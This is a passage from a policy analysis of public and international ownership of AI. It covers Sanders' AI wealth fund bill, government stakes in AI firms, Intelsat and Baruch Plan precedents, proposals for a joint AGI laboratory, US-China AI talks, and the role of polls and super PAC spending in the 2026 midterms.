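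The largest stake by far is 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, for which the government paid $8.9 billion in August 2025. Of this, $5.7 billion was grant money that Intel had already won but not yet received. The stake was worth as much as $61 billion at its peak, but it lost a third of that value within weeks and was worth about $41 billion by October 2026. Taxpayers have done very well so far, but such a volatile stake would be a poor basis for anyone's regular income.

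On 5 June 2026 Trump said publicly that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He hasn't published any terms. OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund in April.

*OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report of 2 July that relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks. They said Sam Altman had suggested the 5% stake to the administration. It would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation at the time, and other leading developers would have given the same percentage to a common fund. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI declined to comment and the deal might need an act of Congress. The Next Web (2026) points out that nobody had settled whether the shares would carry votes, so it is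 unclear whether the offer matches the last row of the table.

Other companies showed little interest. Semafor reported that executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about government stakes. A person familiar with Anthropic's government contacts said in the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* that the company had not discussed equity. An industry source told the newspaper that OpenAI probably wanted government support so that it wouldn't "go belly up". That is a competitor's guess, but a government with $42.6 billion at risk would find it harder to let OpenAI fail. Sanders' bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, though Congress could still fund one with other money.

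Sanders said in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Altman was "not enthusiastic" about his plan for AI companies to give up half their shares.

### Is the public entitled to half?

Sanders argues that AI companies built their products from humanity's books, art, code and conversations without paying for them, so the public should share the profits. This is a good argument for making developers pay something for their training data, but it doesn't explain why the public should own half or why the bill should also cover companies that make chips and robots. Drug companies and engineering firms also build on shared knowledge, and few people think they owe the public half their shares.

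Sanders' worry about jobs gives the fund a better justification. If AI takes over much of the work that people do, income will move from workers to shareholders, and a public stake would return some of it to the public. Congress could also do this by taxing profits more heavily, but a young company may reinvest everything and report no profit for years while its share price climbs. A fund that held shares would gain from that rise immediately, at least on paper.

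Opponents object that the bill takes property from people who paid for it. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also warns of nationalisation. The owners would almost certainly sue, since the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property. Sanders calls the transfer a tax, but a tax payable only in new voting shares would be very unusual, and it is hard to predict how judges would rule.

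Those owners include ordinary savers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) cites retirement accounts as evidence that AI's gains already reach most Americans. If the fund were worth $7 trillion, an equal share would be about $20,600 per person. A saver with less than $41,000 in AI shares would lose less than that when their shares halved in value, so most people would probably come out ahead on paper. However, they could not sell their part of the fund to pay for retirement, as they could with their own shares.

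### Would investors keep paying?

The tax on later share issues is the part of the bill most likely to discourage investment. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the Treasury has received its half, so the fund and the private owners each hold $50 billion. If the company then raises $10 billion from new investors, it must give the fund one free share for every share it sells them.

If the new money adds exactly $10 billion to the company's value, the fund's half is worth $55 billion and the new investors' shares are worth the $10 billion they paid. That leaves $45 billion for the earlier private owners, who have lost $5 billion. They break even only if the $10 billion adds $20 billion to the company's value, so they would reject many investments that would normally be worthwhile.

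Spending from a company's own profits would avoid this problem, because the fund would bear half the cost and receive half the return. But laboratories such as OpenAI depend on outside money. Congress could remove the penalty by levying the tax only once and letting new investment dilute the public stake along with everyone else's. Investors might still stay away if they feared that Congress would impose the tax again.

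The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, expects government directors to slow innovation and deprive customers of new products. Sanders would accept some of this, since he says Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". But if only American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would gain ground.

### Owner, customer and regulator

Public ownership would give the government a financial interest in its own decisions. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that a government with shares in OpenAI would have such an interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. If a safety restriction cut OpenAI's $852 billion value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose about $4 billion and a 50% stake about $43 billion. Officials might still impose the restriction, but the finance ministry would have a reason to argue against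 it.

The government also buys AI, so if it owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, moving contracts to OpenAI would tend to raise the value of its own shares. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that this would give the referee "a personal stake in the teams". Equal stakes in all the leading companies, which Sanders and reportedly Altman want, would remove the reason to favour one of them. But the government would still have a reason to protect them all from new competitors and strict rules.

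These conflicts exist to some extent even if the government owns no shares. It already taxes company profits, so it gains when AI companies do well. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) describes a January 2026 licensing rule under which the government also takes a cut of some AI chip sales to China. It therefore earns money when it approves an export that it could have blocked for security reasons.

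Politicians can also influence a company without the government owning shares in it. CBS News reports that the White House was instrumental in getting Jensen Huang reinstated as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. Trump then said it was "probably not too late" for the government to buy a stake in Nvidia. He personally owns shares in the company, though the White House says that outside institutions manage his investments.

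Voting shares would make such influence legal and permanent. Sanders' bill would allow up to four of the seven commissioners, a majority, to belong to the same party. A party that held the White House and both chambers of Congress could choose all four at once, and they could then vote half the shares in every large AI company. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competing companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still have the same shareholder with the same goals. This arrangement would be more vulnerable to capture than several companies with separate owners.

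### Ring-fenced funds

Supporters can reply that the law could separate the fund's shares and income from day-to-day politics. Trustees would manage the fund independently of the agencies that regulate and buy AI, and a fixed formula would set its payouts.

Alaska's oil fund shows how hard it is to protect the payments. The state has run the fund for 50 years, and it pays a dividend to every eligible resident. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Reason attributes the fluctuations to the state's use of the fund to support its own budget. The fund has survived, so ring-fencing can protect the investments, but legislators still decide how much of the income residents receive. Sanders' fund would have the same weakness because Congress would have to approve the payments every year.

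Protecting the votes from politics would be even harder. A fund without votes would give politicians little power over the companies but leave company executives in charge. If the fund did vote, somebody would have to decide what the public wants. Sanders' commissioners would have to weigh worker welfare against safety and solvency whenever these conflicted. Independent trustees could do this without taking orders from the president, but voters would have little influence over them.

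### Why shares don't make a commons

Even a well-run fund would not provide most of what the Public AI Network and other supporters of public AI are asking for. Under Sanders' bill, citizens would have no right to use a model, inspect its weights or get computing time. They would influence AI only by voting for the politicians who choose the commissioners, whereas members of a commons make the rules themselves.

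The fund could even turn the public against a commons. If a good free public model forced AI companies to cut their prices and the companies' value fell by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion. People who used AI would save money, but everyone's dividend might shrink. Politicians who had promised larger payments would then have a reason to underfund the public model.

The commission could also use its votes to help a commons by pressing companies to publish their older models or to sell computing time to universities at cost. The bill would protect directors from lawsuits if they agreed. A later commission could reverse these decisions, though nobody could take back weights already published.

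Congress could also spend part of the fund's income on public AI, though the bill does not list this use. If the fund received $35 billion a year, a tenth of that would be $3.5 billion. This is eight times what the NAIRR Task Force wanted for a typical year, but only about a third of the annual cost of the European laboratory that the Centre for Future Generations proposed.

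## International ownership: the Baruch Plan, Intelsat and proposals for a joint AI laboratory

Sanders' fund would belong to Americans alone, although people all over the world wrote the books and code that he says AI companies used without paying. Several countries could instead own an AI developer together, so that no single government controlled it. The United States has twice offered to share a new technology in which it led. In 1946 it proposed an international authority to own nuclear plants, but the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with its allies, which built the first global satellite network.

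### An international owner for nuclear energy

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a panel chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity company, how to prevent a nuclear arms race. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the panel's ideas. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published that March, concluded that banning bombs and sending inspectors would not be enough. The same mines, enrichment plants and reactors could be used for electricity or bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what each government intended to do with material it lawfully owned.

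The report proposed that an Atomic Development Authority own or control all dangerous activities, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. Countries could keep safer ones, such as small research reactors, under licence. Any enrichment plant run by a country would then break the rules, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have to find it. The authority would also spread its plants among countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have plants on theirs, and they would have some months of warning before that government had a bomb.

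President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. In June 1946 Baruch added that violators must be punished and that no country could veto the punishment. In the UN Security Council, the Soviet Union and the other four permanent members could each block any action against themselves. Most UN members then sided with the United States, so without the veto the Soviet Union expected to lose every vote, including any vote to punish it.

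The two governments also disagreed about whether disarmament or controls should come first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted all countries to ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and to settle the controls separately. Each plan would have made the other side take its biggest risk first. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans still had the bomb, and the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme. In 1947 the Soviet Union accepted periodic inspections, but not international ownership.

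The UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Acheson and Lilienthal thought Baruch was wrong to attack the veto. But leaving the veto alone would probably not have secured an agreement, because Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and Congress passed a law in 1946 that stopped American officials from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. The United States had a reason to share only if it expected to lose its monopoly soon. Many scientists expected the monopoly to last about five years, but General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 to build a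 bomb.

### How Intelsat shared satellites

The United States also led in communications satellites, and could have built a global system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains why the country chose to work with partners. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race, and a network that served poor countries would win more goodwill if they had joined it freely. The network also needed other countries to allow ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. The likely alternative was a private monopoly run by AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve places beyond the busy route between America and Europe.

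The Intelsat negotiations took only two years. The Americans dealt with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia instead of going through the UN, where they feared Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country. The interim agreements of August 1964 based each member's share of the investment and votes on its expected use of the system. Members earned a return on their capital and had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system and hired other firms to build the satellites.

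Forethought gives the initial American share of Intelsat votes as 60.1%, but it was probably nearer 61%. Later members could take up to 17% of the founders' votes, which was supposed to leave the United States with at least 50.5%. The United States could therefore block any decision. But 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the United States could then proceed with the support of only those three countries. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

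The United States had promised to renegotiate in return for a quick deal on its own terms. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped its share of the vote at 40%, however much it used the system. COMSAT lost its management role after a transition that lasted until 1979. By then Intelsat had covered every inhabited continent for a decade, so the Americans gave up control only after getting most of what they wanted.

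Intelsat stayed at the frontier of its technology and had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over ten years, which no public AI project has come close to. It lost its position when regional satellites and fibre-optic cables competed for its best routes. It had to cut prices to keep customers in rich countries, and because it couldn't charge poor countries more, it cut their prices too. Rich members lost interest in paying for this, especially once the Cold War ended, and privatised Intelsat in 2001. An international AI service that charged everyone the same price could lose support in the same way if companies took its most profitable customers.

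### Who can pass or block a decision

The 40% cap meant the United States could no longer pass anything alone. In a hypothetical laboratory with four members, A has 40 votes, B has 25, C has 20 and D has 15. A simple majority needs more than 50 votes, and a two-thirds majority at least 67.

| Members voting together | Votes | Simple majority | Two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 40 | Can neither pass nor block | Can block |
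| A and any one other | 55 to 65 | Can pass or block | Can block |
| A and any two others | 75 to 85 | Can pass or block | Can pass or block |
| Any two of B, C and D | 35 to 45 | Can neither pass nor block | Can block |
| B, C and D | 60 | Can pass or block | Can block |

Under a simple majority, A needs one partner, and the other three can overrule A if they unite. Under the two-thirds rule, A needs two partners, because A and B together fall two votes short, but A also gains a veto, because the other three can no longer overrule it. The higher threshold therefore protects the largest member as well as the others.

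B, C and D also have the same power under both rules, even if B pays for 25% of the laboratory and D for 15%.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving the United States 52% of the votes, which would let it pass or block any ordinary decision alone.

### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's 2026 proposal is unusually specific, though he wrote it as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. China could join later, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely.

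The eight founders other than the United States would hold 15% of the shares between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves would receive 10% without having to join. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would have no votes. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

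If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 remaining votes, or 67.5%, and would pass the two-thirds threshold alone. Only the second condition, that five other founders agree, would then restrain it. But the draft treaty at the end of the proposal omits that condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes.

The project would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Member countries would need the project's approval to allow any other training run of more than 10²⁷ operations. This limit is 26 times the compute used for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. At the growth rate that Korinek and Vipra report, leading runs would pass it in late 2026, so the rule would bind the largest companies immediately.

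Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut them down. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them, so that at least six founders had to cooperate to read them. These measures would make it harder for the United States to take over the project. But chips need the weights in usable form to run a model, so a government that seized a working data centre might get them. Any founder could also threaten to shut down a service the others had come to depend on.

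A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* raises another problem: a project with many member countries may be unable to keep its technology from spreading. Every extra government adds staff and buildings for spies to target. Intelsat could share its inventions freely partly because armed forces kept their secret satellites separate. A general AI model can't easily be split into civilian and military parts, so a joint laboratory would have to give its members less access than Intelsat did.

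### Other designs, and what middle powers could do

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposes a joint laboratory as part of a wider treaty. Its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* sorts AI by risk. Countries would regulate low-risk AI as they liked and license riskier systems under common standards. Companies could therefore keep most of their business, but only an international laboratory could develop or run very high-risk AI. Nobody could build AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safeguards existed.

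*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) discusses how CIGI's laboratory might work, including how it would protect secret research and respond to threats to global security. It uses as a precedent the Biosafety Level 4 laboratories that handle the deadliest viruses. The comparison suits research on dangerous models better than it suits a public service, because an AI laboratory that kept its models from outside users, as a virus laboratory contains its viruses, would do little to loosen companies' hold on the market.

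Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the two leading countries to jointly back the world's best laboratory. Unlike Intelsat, this plan would include the rival power, so it would face the same disputes as the Baruch Plan over inspection and who moves first. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, prefers a coalition of companies and countries that starts small and grows steadily, which is closer to how Intelsat began.

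These plans would treat existing companies very differently. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, an advocacy proposal, would give them long-term supply contracts and a share of the laboratory's revenue in exchange for staff and technology. That might win their support, but it would also give them strong influence over the new owner. The following table compares the original Intelsat with MacAskill's design and the European laboratory that the Centre for Future Generations proposed.

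| | Intelsat in 1964 | Intelsat for AGI | European laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | United States, Western Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia | Nine founders; others can buy shares | EU countries, neighbours and partners such as Canada |
| Votes | US majority, but allies needed for important decisions | US 52%; higher thresholds for major decisions | Board of member countries has final control |
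| Security | Armed forces had separate satellites | Divided weights and shutdown switches | Sensitive work done in-house; some results secret |
| Access | Service and technical data for members | Cheap but restricted use for cooperating non-members | Licences and rented computing |
| Companies | Competed for contracts | Develop AGI under contract; need approval for other large runs | Contribute money and can keep building their own models |

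The European laboratory is one way for middle powers, meaning rich countries without a leading AI developer, to pool their resources. In MacAskill's plan, the eight founding countries other than the United States have a combined GDP of roughly $20 trillion. If they contributed one percent of that, they would raise $200 billion, a little over a quarter of what the four largest American technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

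Middle powers also control machines that the United States needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced equipment for printing chips. MacAskill suggests that these countries first agree among themselves, then bargain with the United States together, offering secure supplies of chips and equipment and threatening to withhold them. He admits that such threats look unlikely today, and expects them to become credible only if governments believe AGI is close. Withholding equipment would also take effect slowly, since chip factories could keep using the machines they already have. The United States could retaliate much faster by cutting off cloud services or AI models.

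A cheaper option is an international laboratory that studies the safety of other developers' models. Chatham House, a British research institute, notes that CERN's status as an intergovernmental organisation gives it more protection from political pressure than even national laboratories have. A similar AI body could create tests and audit tools that companies have little incentive to produce. But like NAIRR's researchers, it would depend on the companies for access to their models. Unless governments made sharing compulsory, the laboratory might learn about a dangerous capability only after a company had been using it for months.

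### Would it add another racer?

A new laboratory could worsen the race between developers if it came close to the frontier, because the existing leaders would have another rival and one more reason to cut their safety testing short. If it stayed well behind, it would do nothing to reduce the danger. Some safety advocates therefore see a European catch-up laboratory as a distraction from regulating the companies that are ahead.

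MacAskill's plan addresses this by stopping frontier training outside the project in member countries. Like a single national project, it would remove the Western rivals but not the Chinese ones. Non-member countries that hold back from frontier training would get a share of the profits and access to AI products, while the others would be excluded from AI-related trade. China already has strong developers and is building its own chip industry, so losing that trade might not persuade it to stop.

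Middle powers could build a laboratory mainly as a bargaining chip. MacAskill mentions that they could threaten to race faster with fewer precautions, or to sell their model weights to China, unless the United States shared control. But the more credible these threats were, the more they would add to the danger that the joint project was supposed to reduce.

### Would a sole laboratory concentrate too much power?

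A joint laboratory that replaced every other frontier developer would be the largest concentration of AI power, with the same opportunities for abuse as a single national project. MacAskill counts this among his main hesitations, but he argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than any one member, because each government will demand protection from the others and few democratic leaders want to become autocrats.

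That is a good reason to prefer ownership by several governments to ownership by one, though it is less persuasive when one member can pass most decisions alone. The founders' votes on model releases would prevent some abuses, but the United States could still decide budgets and other ordinary matters by itself, and those decisions can determine who gets computing time.

The plan would also do little for people outside the founding countries. Half of the 10% for cooperating countries would be divided equally and half by population. India, with almost a fifth of the world's people, would get only about 1% of the shares, while the eight smaller founders would average nearly 2% each. MacAskill concedes that such a small founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust" but thinks it may be the only feasible one.

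A joint project would spread power more widely if its members also shared copies of older models that their own institutions could run. Each country could then leave without losing all access. Sharing copies would make theft and misuse easier, so members would have to agree on when a model was safe enough to share. Under the 52% plan, the United States could block every such agreement.

### Should a treaty come first?

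Many safety advocates want governments to begin with a treaty banning the most dangerous uses and developments of AI, then add inspectors to enforce it. They argue that the world needs enforcement more than another research laboratory. Governments protected the ozone layer in this order, with a general convention in 1985 and binding limits two years later. In July 2026 the think tank Strategic Foresight Group proposed a similar approach for AI in *The essential convergence*, drawing on the landmine ban and arms control.

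Such a treaty has some basis. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, published by the Geneva security institute GCSP, notes that the Shanghai AI Lab requires tests for extreme risks before release, and that European law and an Emirati developer have related safeguards. Common tests would be much easier to negotiate than shared ownership of a laboratory.

But inspectors would need to be able to find violations. At the chip speed assumed in the European example, a run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 320,000 chips for 90 days. A data centre that large uses several hundred megawatts of electricity and would be hard to hide. If better methods cut the computing needed for the same capability by two-thirds each year, however, about 36,000 chips would be enough after two years. The limit would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to watch smaller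 and smaller sites.

The Acheson-Lilienthal panel would have favoured combining ownership with inspection. If only a joint laboratory may train the largest models, inspectors don't have to judge whether another developer's large training run is safe, because any unapproved run breaks the rules. Inspectors still have to find unapproved runs, so a laboratory can't replace a treaty. However, an institution can exist before the agreement it enforces. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which now inspects nuclear plants, opened in 1957, eleven years before countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

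Whether governments start with a treaty or a joint laboratory should depend on what they want to achieve. A treaty banning the most dangerous AI could start sooner and wouldn't require raising hundreds of billions of dollars. But a company that obeyed every safety rule could still decide who used its models and on what terms, so a treaty alone would leave most of today's concentration of power in place. CIGI's tiered plan would allow countries to sign a treaty now and negotiate shared computing or a laboratory separately.

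### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but not shared ownership. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in September 2026, they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing models and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

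Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and for AI to always remain under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against global AI regulation the same day.

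On 20 November Trump nonetheless said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details or timetable. He may be willing to make a deal with one rival while refusing rules that many countries write together. Bessent said the same day that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations count or how anyone would check compliance. Without inspections, each government would have to trust what the other said about its most secret systems.

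The two governments are still trying to get ahead of each other. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Bessent argues in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that thinks this way has little reason to put its best laboratory under joint control, and China would gain little from a joint laboratory in which the United States held 52% of the votes.

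The warning channel and shared tests are more realistic, because neither country has to give up its models or chips. If they work, each government will have some evidence about whether the other keeps its word, which the United States and the Soviet Union lacked in 1946. Trump expects to meet Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), a Russian news report.

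## The political will that exists and the will that is missing

Shared ownership between countries and a public laboratory in a single country both depend on what each government can do at home. A government that wanted a lasting AI commons would have to keep funding it, let a board, users or courts overrule the government, and resist companies that stood to lose business. The next government would also have to continue the project. Supporting the idea in most opinion polls takes much less commitment, because respondents can approve of it without giving anything up.

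### Rules, shares and a public service

In 2026 Americans supported regulating AI by very large margins. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), a widely reported poll of 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June, found less support for public shareholding, but still a majority. The sample represented all adults, including retired people, although Cawley's (2026) headline, *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half*, describes the supporters as employees.

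Verasight asked all respondents about three regulations. It then asked them about a proposal to transfer 50% of AI companies' stock to "a fund owned by the American public", attributing it to "a Senator" for half the sample and to Bernie Sanders for the other half.

| Proposal | Support | Strong support, lowest to highest age group |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must publish safety test results for their most powerful systems | 89% | 47–63% |
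| Independent evaluators must review those systems before deployment | 89% | 45–60% |
| The federal government may block the release of a risky system | 81% | 40–52% |
| Companies transfer half their stock, no senator named | 69% | 16–25% |
| Companies transfer half their stock, Sanders named | 64% | 21–30% |

The five-point drop when Verasight named Sanders is about as large as the margin of error for comparing the two halves, so his name may have made no difference. The low share of strong support is more revealing. The stock question had no "unsure" option, and between a third and more than half of respondents chose "unsure" on other questions that offered it, so many of the 69% probably had no firm opinion. The question also didn't mention who would vote the shares or what the transfer might do to people's retirement savings.

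Polls about government stakes in companies are generally less encouraging. Napolitan News Service (2025) surveyed 1,000 registered voters in August 2025, just after the government bought its stake in Intel. It found that 56% disapproved of government ownership of companies, although 43% favoured the Intel purchase and 38% opposed it. Respondents wanted the government to sell the stock as quickly as possible, by 43% to 32%. The Washington Times (2025) reported that same month that a PUP Research survey of 600 people had found clear bipartisan support for the Intel deal. PUP's analysis linked the deal to competition with China, which may help explain the difference. In July 2026, Opinion Today (2026) listed a CNBC poll under a headline describing voters as wary of government ownership.

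A September 2026 poll of Democratic voters came closer to measuring support for a public AI service. Its sponsor, who favours nationalisation, reports the results in *Popularist Public Ownership* (People's Policy Project, 2026). A supermajority supported public ownership and operation of healthcare and the electrical grid, and a slight majority supported it for railways. For AI, the article reports only that far more voters supported public ownership and operation than opposed it, so support could still be below half. The poll also left out Republicans and independents, whose votes a lasting programme would need.

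Someone who wants the government to take over OpenAI may see no need for a public model that competes with it, and someone who wants a public model may see no need for a takeover. None of these polls measured whether people would use such a model or pay taxes for it.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in its September survey of 2,051 adults with YouGov, more people wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it. Most wanted to slow AI down without stopping it. A public developer would need some government promotion, so its supporters would have to explain why a country that wants AI development to slow down should pay for another developer.

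European opinion also seems clearer on rules than on ownership. In a Eurobarometer survey published in February 2025, 84% of respondents said that AI in the workplace needs careful management to protect privacy and transparency. Budgets are better evidence of willingness to pay than surveys, and Europe's budget record is weak, as the shrinking public funding for the gigafactories shows.

### Whom people trust, and how much they care

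Americans distrust AI companies more than they distrust government. In the Verasight survey, 43% thought companies designed their proposals for regulation mainly to benefit themselves, and only 9% thought the aim was to protect the public. About half wanted the government to have the final say in disputes over AI safety, compared with 15% who preferred the companies.

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll published in October by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. A voter could therefore want public control of AI in principle and still oppose giving that control to the current president. An independent board would help, but to create one, the government would have to accept limits on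 its own power.

Agreement between the parties may also be weakening. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. If public AI becomes a Democratic cause, a Republican government will have more reason to cancel it.

How much voters appear to care about AI depends on how pollsters ask. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people in January and found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. After the November midterms, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that only 1% of voters named AI as the issue that drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet in the NBC exit poll, 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a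 major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

These results are compatible because Cygnal counted people who put AI above every other issue, while NBC's respondents could call several issues important. The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy still ranked above AI in the exit polls. So a politician can lose votes over AI, but few voters will punish one who quietly cuts a public computing budget.

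Voters were most decisive about data centres. According to Mills, the industry's side won only one of 41 contests, as voters approved 27 local measures to restrict or oppose data centres and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers. Other trackers give different totals. Opposition was about as strong in Republican areas as in Democratic ones.

This anger is directed at AI companies, but it could also hurt a public project. In the NBC poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and a public one would use as much electricity and water and make as much noise. Residents might accept it if they got computing time for their schools or cheaper power, but nobody has shown this on a large scale.

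### What the money bought

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections independently of the candidates, fought over AI rules in 2026. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

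*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published in The Intercept, traces the spending through federal election filings. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running for a Manhattan seat. Public First spent more supporting him than Leading the Future spent opposing him, but he lost. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

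Citing the same analysis, HR NEWS (2026) reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million. Sledge's sources thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by AI super PACs (Common Dreams, 2026). One of the poll's two sponsors campaigns for AI regulation, but the networks' retreat suggests that they also worried their money would put voters off.

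*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future still spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator in South Carolina in the last weeks of her campaign. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

After the election, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) put Public First's total at more than $63 million and Leading the Future's at at least $54 million. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won seats in Congress, as did 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future. Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted only competitive races and found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine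 of the twelve called by the next morning. But that figure mostly reflects the crypto industry, whose main super PAC alone spent $166 million.

The midterms show that candidates can defy AI companies and win. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who both wrote state AI laws, will enter the House. But AI may not have decided the election, since Democrats also gained from a national swing against Trump's party. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* quotes an investment analyst who saw the vote as a referendum on AI, but also reports warnings that many other issues shaped it.

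No one won a mandate for public AI either. HR NEWS lists Public First's aims as transparency rules, export controls on chips and keeping state AI laws. Much of the money opposing Leading the Future came from people at a rival AI company, which would also lose customers to a good public model.

The industry may not need to win many elections. NDTV Profit points out that blocking or weakening a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one. A public AI bill would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, a House majority and the president's signature. The programme would then need funding every year, giving its opponents an annual chance to defeat it.

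### Why a few companies out-organise millions of users

The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People with a common interest often fail to act on it because each can benefit without contributing. The problem is usually worse in large groups, where one person's contribution makes little difference and nobody notices if it is missing.

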